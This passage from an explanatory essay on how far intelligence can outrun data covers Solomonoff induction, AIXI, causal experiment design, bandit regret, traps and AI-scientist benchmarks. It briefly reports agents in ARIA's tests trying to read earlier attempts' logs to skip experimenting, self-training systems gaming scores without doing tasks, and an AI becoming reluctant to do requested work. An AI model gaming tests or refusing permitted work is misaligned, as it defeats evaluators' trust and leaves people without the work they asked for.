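The second term on the left is the information *Z* adds about *X* once *Y* is known. It is zero, because *Z* depends on the world only through *Y*. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a car's number plate, and an 8 and a B would have left exactly the same smudge. No software can tell from the smudge which it was. An "enhanced" version may show a crisp 8, but the added detail comes from information about other number plates built into the program. That background information is legitimate evidence and counts as part of *Y*. A superintelligence that had absorbed the whole existing record could infer much more from a new photograph than a newborn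 mind could, but it still couldn't extract information that the record and the photograph together don't contain.

The inequality does not limit how well a system can use information it already has. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. A better reasoner could have explained it sooner from the same figures. But once a system has extracted everything its data contain about a question, it can learn more only from a new observation.

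### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, that wastes as little data as possible. It treats everything observed so far as a string of bits and starts with every program that a universal computer can run. A program *L* bits long gets the weight 2^(−*L*), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The method then discards every program whose output contradicts the observations. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

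Each extra bit halves a program's starting weight, so the shortest explanations count most, but every explanation starts with some weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Ockham's preference for the simplest. A program that merely lists the observations is about as long as the list, so it gets very little weight.

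The method comes with a guarantee. Let μ be the true probabilities that govern the observations, and *K*(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes them. At every step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit, and square it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the limit on the expected total, however long the sequence runs:

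total expected squared error < ½ ln 2 × *K*(μ) ≈ 0.35 × *K*(μ)

(The *Treatise* gives *K*(μ) ln 2, twice as much, because it sums the error over both possible values of the next bit.) For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. A probability that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 1,400, however many bits the predictor sees.

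If the world contains no chance, a predictor that always bets on the bit with more weight behind it makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Each mistake eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and the method never discards it, so the total can halve at most 1,000 times.

These are small numbers for an infinite future, but a real scene would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, because *K*(μ) includes the bridge rules and the accidents of history as well as the laws. If all of that took a megabyte, the limit on total squared error would be about 2.8 million. The guarantee also doesn't specify when the errors will come or what they will concern. A reasoner might use most of the information in three frames to learn about the lens and the room.

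Even a perfectly informed predictor makes mistakes when outcomes depend on chance. Hutter imagines a dealer who throws one of two dice each round, choosing between them by a fixed rule. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knew the rule would still guess wrong a third of the time. By Hutter's bound, a player who had to learn the rule by Solomonoff induction, and always bet on the likelier colour, would be in profit after at most about 230 rounds for each bit of the rule's length. For a ten-bit rule, that is at most about 2,300 rounds.

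The guarantee weakens when only part of the data follows a computable pattern and the rest can be anything, as in a sequence where every second bit repeats the one before it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider such cases in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The errors on the predictable bits still shrink to zero, but the known limit on their total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. If that program were 1,000 bits long, the limit would be far too large to guarantee anything in practice.

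Solomonoff induction never becomes completely certain either. After a million ones in a row, it still gives a tiny probability to the next digit being zero. That probability is slightly higher after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "stop after a million" is a shorter rule than "stop after 982,093". Nobody can run the method, since no computer can check every program. Genewein and colleagues note that crude approximations exist but need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

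### What AIXI's optimality promises

AIXI, the ideal agent with the top intelligence score, extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It is optimal only on average over these environments, and its score is also an average over them. Genewein and colleagues similarly claim that Solomonoff induction has the lowest total prediction error and makes the fewest mistakes on average. It could still make many mistakes in the one world that exists.

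An agent with the right built-in knowledge of its environment can outperform AIXI there. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, acknowledges that any policy based on a better estimate of the true environment will do this, though it will probably do worse than AIXI elsewhere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by a newly started AIXI, because it would have to learn about driving, while Google's system already has that knowledge. Where one wrong move does permanent damage, AIXI might make that move before it has learned to avoid it.

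AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal, because some environments reward doing nothing. AIXI also gets the top score for intelligence, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this follows from the definition of the score, which is the same average that AIXI maximises.

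Leike and Hutter found a further problem in the choice of universal computer. A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. For prediction, switching computers changes the error bounds only by a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant hardly matters over a long sequence, but over three frames it could easily decide whether Newton's or Einstein's theory is favored. AIXI has no such guarantee, and an unlucky choice of computer can make it behave disastrously. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a chosen computer.

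### How far people fall short

Nobody has measured how far human scientists are from the ideal, and an exact measurement is impossible because the ideal cannot be computed. Yudkowsky offers no calculation for his view that the gap is enormous. For some simple tasks, though, the best possible performance is easy to work out. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Horace Barlow asked people to judge differences in the density of random dots. At their best they were about 50% efficient. A perfect statistician would have needed about half as much data to do equally well, so human vision leaves little room for improvement on that task.

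The gap is probably much wider for scientific theories, where people can overlook a connection for years, as they did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. But any estimate of its size would depend on how much earlier knowledge one counts as data. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell described a program that found laws of motion, including the conservation of energy, in recordings of swinging pendulums within hours or days. Physicists needed centuries to find such laws, but the researchers gave the program a head start by choosing a system with simple laws, converting the video into positions and having it search for quantities that stay constant. People also get a head start, because their brains evolved to expect solid objects in three-dimensional space. If their ancestors' experience counts as data, people are less efficient than they look, and a machine trained on human writing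 gets part of the same head start.

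## What can be found out only by experiment?

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He had in mind a story told at the time by people who expected a sudden technological leap. In the story, an AI smarter than any human takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how proteins fold, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the parts of a tiny machine that can build better ones. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

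Kelly accepts that people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045. His argument against the story has four premises:

1. The existing record doesn't contain enough data to explain how cells age or to build a working fusion reactor.
2. Thinking cannot supply the missing data, so they have to come from experiments.
3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.
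4. A simulated cell may run fast, but researchers still have to check it against real cells, at the pace of real cells.

He concludes that the AI will make no instant discoveries in the day or even the year after it arrives, though he hopes it will speed up science significantly.

The premise that thinking cannot supply missing data is sound, and amounts to the data processing inequality. But Kelly only asserts that the data are missing. He is probably right about fusion. Physicists understand the basic reaction well, but no machine has yet shown how a reactor's walls hold up under years of bombardment by fast neutrons. For ageing, nobody knows how much of the answer is already in published research. Kelly also goes too far when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider, since Einstein learned something new about gravity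 from old measurements of Mercury's orbit.

### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often have all the pieces of a discovery and fail to put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years. These cases make it plausible that existing knowledge also contains overlooked inventions. They don't show that a cure for ageing is one of them, and somebody still had to build a balloon to find out whether it would fly.

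The reply also argues that a good reasoner needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what he looked like, and picking one face out of 5,000 familiar ones takes only about 12 bits. Someone who had never seen Napoleon would have learned very little about his face from the portrait.

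*Think Twice* concedes that science needs experiments and that models need physical tests. It lists four ways to get more out of experiments: run them faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. One existing machine tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A more intelligent experimenter might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to learn.

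The reply does not refute Kelly's premise that experiments are needed, but it does challenge his unstated assumption that an AI would need experimental programmes about as large as ours. It makes this point well about ageing. Kelly seems to assume that doctors must understand the cell thoroughly before they can extend life, but repairing damage faster than it builds up might be enough. The reply even suggests that biologists may already know enough to develop such repairs, which would contradict Kelly's premise about missing data, but it offers no evidence and admits that nobody can tell.

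### Why watching is not enough

A system that could observe everything and touch nothing would still have trouble finding out what causes what. Suppose researchers measure a protein in the blood of 1,000 old mice and test the strength of their muscles:

| | Weak muscles | Strong muscles |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 410 | 90 |
| Low protein | 90 | 410 |

Of the mice with high protein, 82% have weak muscles, compared with 18% of the others. The protein might be weakening the muscles, weak muscles might be releasing the protein into the blood, or a hidden infection might be causing both. An infection would explain these figures if half the mice had it and it independently raised the chances of high protein and of weak muscles from 10% to 90% each. Then 405 infected mice and 5 uninfected ones would have both, which matches the 410 in the table. The other three cells would match too.

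All three explanations predict exactly the same table, so by Bayes' rule the data would favour none of them, even with measurements from a million mice. In the same way, the falling apple favoured neither Newton nor Einstein. To choose between the explanations, a superintelligence would have to rely on whatever else it knew about proteins, muscles and infections.

An intervention can distinguish between the explanations. The researchers toss a coin for each mouse to decide whether to raise or lower its protein with a drug. The coin toss is unrelated to infections or muscles, so any difference between the groups must come from the protein. If the protein weakens muscles, 82% of the high group and 18% of the low group will be weak. Under either of the other explanations, about half of each group will be weak. A second experiment could then weaken the muscles of randomly chosen mice, for example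 by resting their legs in casts, and check whether the protein rises. If it doesn't, infection is the remaining explanation.

Observation alone does sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. Flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated in cars generally. But among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern shows that both faults stop cars from starting.

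For years, observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to hormones or a placebo, found slightly more heart disease in the hormone group. One likely reason for the difference is that women who chose to take hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. An AI that had read only the earlier studies could have wrongly concluded, as doctors did, that hormones protect against heart disease.

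### Learning from what others did

Records of experts' actions can mislead a learner in another way, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed in 2021. In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have infection A and half have infection B, and each infection responds only to its own drug. The doctor can identify the infection by examining the patient, and every patient recovers, but she records only the drug she gave and the result.

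A system that learns to imitate these records will prescribe each drug half the time and expect every patient to recover. But it hasn't examined anybody, so it will choose the right drug for only half of them. The doctor's choice of drug A was a sign that the patient had infection A. The system treats its own choice as the same sign, even though it chose at random. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a delusion.

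Their remedy is for the system to treat its own actions as interventions, which reveal nothing about the patient until the result comes in. It would then correctly expect half its patients to recover. To cure the rest, it would need information that the records lack, which it could get from better notes or by giving one drug and switching to the other if the patient did not improve.

### How few experiments would be enough?

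*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012, first presented in 2005) gives the number of experiments a perfect experimenter would need to find all the causal links among *N* variables.

Randomising a variable cuts it off from everything that normally influences it. If the experimenter randomises A and B varies with A, then A affects B. If B does not vary with A, either B affects A or there is no direct link. To find out which, the experimenter can randomise B and leave A alone, or leave both alone and see whether they vary together. The experimenter learns nothing about how A and B affect each other by randomising both.

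An experimenter who can set only one variable at a time needs *N* − 1 experiments for *N* variables in the worst case, however well she uses each result to choose the next experiment. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 experiments.

Setting many variables at once takes far fewer. One way to do it is to number the variables and write the numbers in binary, giving each digit its own experiment. The experimenter randomises every variable that has a 1 in that position, independently of the others, and only watches the rest. Seven variables need three experiments:

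| Variable | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (000) | watch | watch | watch |
| 1 (001) | watch | watch | set |
| 2 (010) | watch | set | watch |
| 3 (011) | watch | set | set |
| 4 (100) | set | watch | watch |
| 5 (101) | set | watch | set |
| 6 (110) | set | set | watch |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment in which the experimenter sets one variable and observes the other. The same three experiments also provide the second test that each pair needs. An eighth variable, numbered 111, would be set in all three, so she would need a fourth experiment in which she set nothing.

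In general, the number of experiments is log₂ *N*, rounded down, plus one, which gives 10 for 1,000 variables and 20 for a million. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that no plan with fewer experiments is enough in the worst case. The figures for 1,000 variables happen to be almost exactly the ten and the thousand in *Think Twice*. But the reduction comes from a design that any statistician can copy and a laboratory that can set about 500 variables at once. If the laboratory could set only ten at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula would give a programme of about 265 experiments.

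The ten experiments would also have to be very large. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, each of which may or may not be directly linked, so the results must together contain at least one bit for each pair. A good design reduces the number of experiments needed, but not the total information they must provide.

The theorem assumes that no unmeasured cause affects two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the choice of cases to study is unbiased. It also assumes that influences never exactly cancel out, and that each experiment is large enough to rule out chance. Ageing violates several of these assumptions, because hormones, nerves and muscles influence one another in loops and nobody has measured everything that matters. Switching off half of a mouse's genes at once would also kill the mouse. An experimenter who already knew some of the links from reading could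 often manage with fewer experiments than the worst case requires.

### Discovering the rules of invented worlds

Tests by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) give some idea of how well current AI systems choose experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, themed on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world follows about five rules that don't hold on Earth, so a model cannot recall them. The model has three to six fictitious instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules.

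The researchers split the work among several copies of a language model. One explores the world, another proposes hypotheses, a third picks which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the system submits a theory. Other models then count how many of the true rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

In the cause-and-effect world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini found two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. Scores rose considerably in the six months before the report came out in June 2026.

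These results count against the view that language models can only repeat or rearrange what they have read. But the scoring was generous. The researchers kept each model's best of three runs in each world and did not deduct points for false rules, so a system that found three rules and invented two more could score the same as one that found only those three. Everything in these worlds was also observable, whereas a real scientist may not know which instrument to build.

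A second test measured how efficiently the models experimented. They had to find the best recipe for a material with 40 adjustable ingredients, using noisy measurements, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered their score. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt. GPT-5.4 used about 35, or 22.5 when it also had notes on strategy from earlier attempts.

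The agents also looked for ways to avoid experimenting. In early runs, some tried to read logs from previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha consider this sensible, since old logs are useful evidence, but they had to block access to keep the test fair.

### A disputed enzyme

In biology it can be hard to say how much of a discovery came from reading. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that the company's AI had made a discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

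Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, examined about 3,500 candidates more closely and picked the 20 most interesting, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent noticed a long series of repeats beside an enzyme gene, compared it with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the system also includes a partner gene and occurs in giant viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

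Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying the same system for four years without publishing on it. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He suspects that the company's search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests.

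According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The article also reports Mestre's statement that his group identified the system's RNA molecules in data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic says its AI found the same data by itself. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described an enzyme of this kind in a giant virus, next to a stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats and propose that they, the enzyme and the partner gene form one system.

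Whichever group found the pattern first, both appear to have done so largely by analysing other laboratories' data. The agents did in less than a day what Anthropic estimates would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But nobody yet knows what the system does. The repeats produce a set of short RNAs, which may or may not interact with the enzyme. The genes and the repeats sit side by side in viral DNA, which suggests that they work together but doesn't prove it. To test this, biologists could delete the repeats in some viruses and disable the enzyme in others, and see how well each kind still infects bacteria.

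## Must a learner make mistakes?

A system that has to experiment will sometimes get results it didn't want. In the LessWrong essay *Superintelligent AI Will Make Mistakes*, Juggins argues from this that no AI can outgrow failure. Agents become intelligent by acting, and they often fail because they are attempting things they can't yet do. However many tasks they master, there is always a harder one to attempt. Practice in simulations helps only up to a point, because real tasks eventually differ too much from the simulated ones.

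Juggins uses the term *incompetence gap* for the distance between what an AI attempts and what it can do reliably. An assistant that books flights without error has a wide gap if its owner tells it to run the airline. On this view, a more intelligent AI still has a gap, but on harder tasks.

A pocket calculator has almost no incompetence gap, because it attempts only arithmetic. An ASI could likewise refuse every task outside its proven abilities, but then it would gain few new abilities and be less useful to its owners. Juggins expects companies to release impressive systems that also get a lot wrong. An AI that knew how badly it could fail might become reluctant to do some tasks people ask of it.

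A system may not need to solve the hardest tasks to get what it wants, even though there is always a harder one, such as factorising a larger number. A commenter on the essay imagines a problem that a person could solve with a thousand years of thought and a hundred different first attempts, all made at once, of which only one has to work. If each attempt had a 5% chance and they failed independently, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time, but if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, they would all fail.

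### Learning from other people's failures

Language models are the obvious problem for the claim that agents become intelligent by acting, because they got most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. They still made mistakes while learning. A model in training predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts itself, and it repeats this a vast number of times. But wrongly predicting a word in an old newspaper doesn't do the harm that a failed action can.

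The commenter who imagined the hundred attempts also asked Juggins whether schools and books were worthless. Juggins agreed that reading reduces the number of failures a learner needs, but said most theoretical knowledge comes from people who tried things and wrote down what happened. A reader of a mushroom guide can avoid the death cap because other people ate it. Juggins's reply is weaker than the original claim, since the failures need not be the learner's own. It still matters for a system attempting something radically new, because there are no earlier failures at that task to learn from.

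The commenter answered that existing facts may already be enough to work out how to do many things that nobody has done. For example, the designers of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had never detonated a uranium bomb, but they understood the parts well enough to skip a full-scale test, and it worked. They trusted their plutonium design less, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert first. Both bombs were new, so the amount of trial and error a task needs depends on how well the builders understand the parts and their interactions, as well as on novelty.

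*Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong essay, goes further than Juggins and argues that a shortage of data soon limits any intelligence, however large the model. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human play within days because it could generate as many games as it needed by playing against itself. An AI can't generate real-world data this way. The engineers of the moon landings had the budget to fail at building rockets until they had enough data, while Arctic explorers who lacked the Inuit's knowledge starved. The essay concludes that an AI facing an unprecedented task would have to collect data by "trying and conspicuously failing". One reader objected that this depends on the task, and that intelligence is partly how fast one learns. The objection seems right, but faster learning reduces the number of failures without necessarily eliminating them.

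One of Juggins's readers expects mistakes almost to disappear at some extreme level of superintelligence, because the system would simulate molecules from atoms, cells from molecules, and eventually people and societies. A simulation of a million identical particles needs only one set of parameters, so it takes little data to fit. But those parameters don't specify where each particle is, and an error in the model of molecules carries over into the model of cells.

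A 2019 OpenAI experiment with a robot hand shows what simulation can and can't do. The hand's controller learned to turn a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, where the developers randomly varied properties such as friction and the size of the cube. It then worked on the physical hand without any practice on it. But when the cube was as scrambled as possible, the hand solved it only about 20% of the time.

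### The price of finding out

Mathematicians have worked out how many wrong choices a good learner must make in a very simple case, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different, unknown payout rates. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces this *bandit problem* to a 1933 paper about clinical trials. A doctor wants to give the next patient whichever treatment has done best so far, but has to keep trying the others in case their early results were unlucky. A method's *regret* is how much worse it does on average than someone who knew the best option from the start.

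Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and the other for 60%, and the doctor doesn't know which is which. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound for every method that is consistently good, meaning that its wrong choices grow more slowly than any power of the number of patients, whatever the true success rates are. Of the first *n* patients, such a method must on average give the worse treatment to at least about

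ln *n* / *D*.

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. It measures how much evidence each patient on the worse treatment provides, on average, that its success rate isn't really 60%:

*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

For 10,000 patients the bound is 9.21 / 0.0204, or roughly 450. About 45 fewer patients recover than if the doctor had known the better treatment all along.

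The reason is that giving up on a treatment is itself risky. Suppose the doctor abandons the worse treatment after trying it on *m* patients. If it were really the better one, with a success rate just above 60%, the probability of equally poor results through bad luck would be roughly e^(−*mD*). In that case, nearly all of the 10,000 patients would get the wrong treatment. To keep the expected damage to about one patient, the doctor has to make that probability about 1 in 10,000, which requires *m* to be about 450.

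Some methods come close to this minimum. They estimate the highest success rate each treatment could plausibly have and pick the treatment with the highest estimate. This favors treatments that have been tried on few patients, because their success rates are less certain. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves guarantees for two such methods that match the leading term of the bound. The bound grows slowly with the number of patients, from 450 for 10,000 patients to about 680 for a million.

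The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of patients grows without limit. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) includes a correction term that vanishes in that limit. With 10,000 patients, a doctor who gave each treatment to 300 and then used whichever had done better would give the worse one to about 360 on average, which is below the bound of 450. But this doctor would have a 0.7% chance of using the worse treatment for all the remaining patients. With a million patients, the average would be about 7,000, ten times the bound, because the method isn't consistently good.

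The number of wrong choices also depends heavily on how different the options are. For success rates of 10% and 90%, the formula gives about five wrong choices among 10,000 patients. For 50% and 51%, it gives 46,000, which exceeds the total number of patients. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) cautions that the bound isn't very informative in finite time when the options are nearly equal.

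Thinking harder would not help the doctor, because the outcomes provide only limited evidence, but knowing more would. A system that understood the disease might know beforehand which treatment was better, or might tell from a blood test which treatment would work for each patient. The bound applies to whatever uncertainty remains. Each of the 450 choices may be sensible given what the doctor knows at the time, and is a mistake only by the strict standard of infallibility.

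### Actions that cannot be undone

The doctor in the bandit problem can always switch treatments for the next patient, but some choices, called *traps*, permanently close off better outcomes. Much of the theory of learning by trial and error excludes traps by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment, an agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation. This is a modest demand, because even an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

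Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event will either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because, for example, an autopilot that could no longer crash the plane would hardly have enough control to fly it.

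The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a state of near-maximal reward for ever, which is called the No Heaven assumption. Suppose the agent has jumped off a certain wall nine times and decides never to do so again. In some computable world that matches everything it has seen, a tenth jump would bring maximal reward for ever. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable world can't ignore this one, so it has to jump again, and the same reasoning applies after every jump. It therefore tries everything infinitely often. If some course of action has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

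The theorem gives no timescale for any of this, and it might take longer than the age of the universe. It also applies only to agents that treat every computable world as possible, however absurd. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. Three well-known designs with one of these two optimality guarantees have the same outcome even without the No Heaven assumption.

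A cautious agent can avoid this, but only by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. AIXI, the ideal agent, isn't asymptotically optimal either, and may at some point stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that chooses between two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes.

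The agent also values a reward at 90% of the same reward one step earlier. At the start, trying the uncertain button once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 99% sure that the button will never give a reward, and another try is worth less than 0.46. It plays safe from then on, so if the button starts to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

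So an agent in a world with traps must either keep taking risks that may destroy it or accept that it may be missing something better. Neither policy is infallible. Reading partly helps, because the written record describes many traps that other people fell into, such as the death cap.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploring to a trusted mentor. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, provided that it doesn't give too much weight to the very distant future. In a simple test with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But a superintelligence with a human mentor would be guaranteed only to do at least as well as that human, and it would explore only what the human was willing to try.

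### The era of experience

Two well-known AI researchers support Juggins's claim about acting. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that systems can become competent at many things by imitating people, but probably can't become superhuman at many important ones that way. They think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Human data also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that no one has discovered yet.

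AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to be rewarded for the measured consequences of their actions instead of an expert's opinion of them. An expert who only reads a cake's recipe has to guess whether the cake is good, but someone who has eaten it can report. A system that learns to please the expert will never discover a cake that the expert underrates. In a talk reported in *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025), Sutton showed a video of a baby examining its toys as an example of generating new knowledge in a way language models can't. According to the blog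 post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly with about a billion dollars in initial funding.

Those who expect more from *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, mostly reply that a learner needs some prior knowledge or structure to start from. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution. Animals are born with brains that evolution has shaped, so they don't learn everything from scratch either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, argued afterwards that imitation and trial and error complement each other. AlphaProof is an example, since it began with human proofs.

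The two sides therefore differ mainly over what practice adds to a pretrained model. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared language models before and after training by trial and error. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models solved more when each had hundreds, which suggests that practice had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for longer and reported that it solved problems the original had failed on every attempt. Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, so they don't settle how much practice can add.

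In mathematics and programming, an AI can practise easily because a computer can check the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to extend this kind of practice to other tasks, with systems that generate their own exercises, build their own practice environments and judge their own work. Such a system could make many mistakes without learning from them. It may learn to get high scores without doing the task, its exercises may become too similar, or its practice environment may misrepresent the real one. The parts that set, solve and mark the exercises can also adapt to one another, so that scores rise while performance, measured independently, stagnates or falls.

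A learner also has to remember what it learned. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that today's neural networks are incapable of *continual learning*, because training on a new task destroys what they knew before. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden thinks this becomes impractical as the examples accumulate. A language model can adapt within a conversation, but this doesn't change its network.

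AI systems can retain some of what they learn. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that models which learned a new task by trial and error forgot less of what they already knew than models which learned it equally well from examples. Systems can also keep written notes, which reduced the number of experiments GPT-5.4 needed in ARIA's materials test. But where neither method works, every copy of a system may repeat a mistake that one copy has already made.

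Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in learning from experience. If a system had a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, it could notice people's alarm, and they could correct its reward step by step before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee success. This correction also depends on the early errors being survivable and reversible, so it would fail if one of them led into a trap.

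### Bigger attempts, costlier errors

Juggins says in the comments on the essay that a superintelligence would be dangerous even if its plans often failed, although some readers took the essay to mean that such failures would make it less dangerous than people fear. It could still overpower people deliberately, and it could also kill them by accident, for example by botching an experiment in advanced physics that no human could follow. One reader pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, and that human mistakes at that level don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans.

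A lower error rate doesn't make a system safer if people trust it with tasks where failure is much more harmful. Suppose an AI fails a hundred times less often than human experts, so its owners give it tasks where each failure does a thousand times as much harm. The expected harm per task is then ten times higher than before. The system's record would look excellent until the first large failure, and a long run of successes on smaller tasks would be weak evidence about the larger ones.

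In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the lithium in the bomb, would add almost nothing. Their predecessors in 1945 could not have made this mistake, because they didn't know how to build such a bomb. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

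## How much could greater intelligence speed up discovery?

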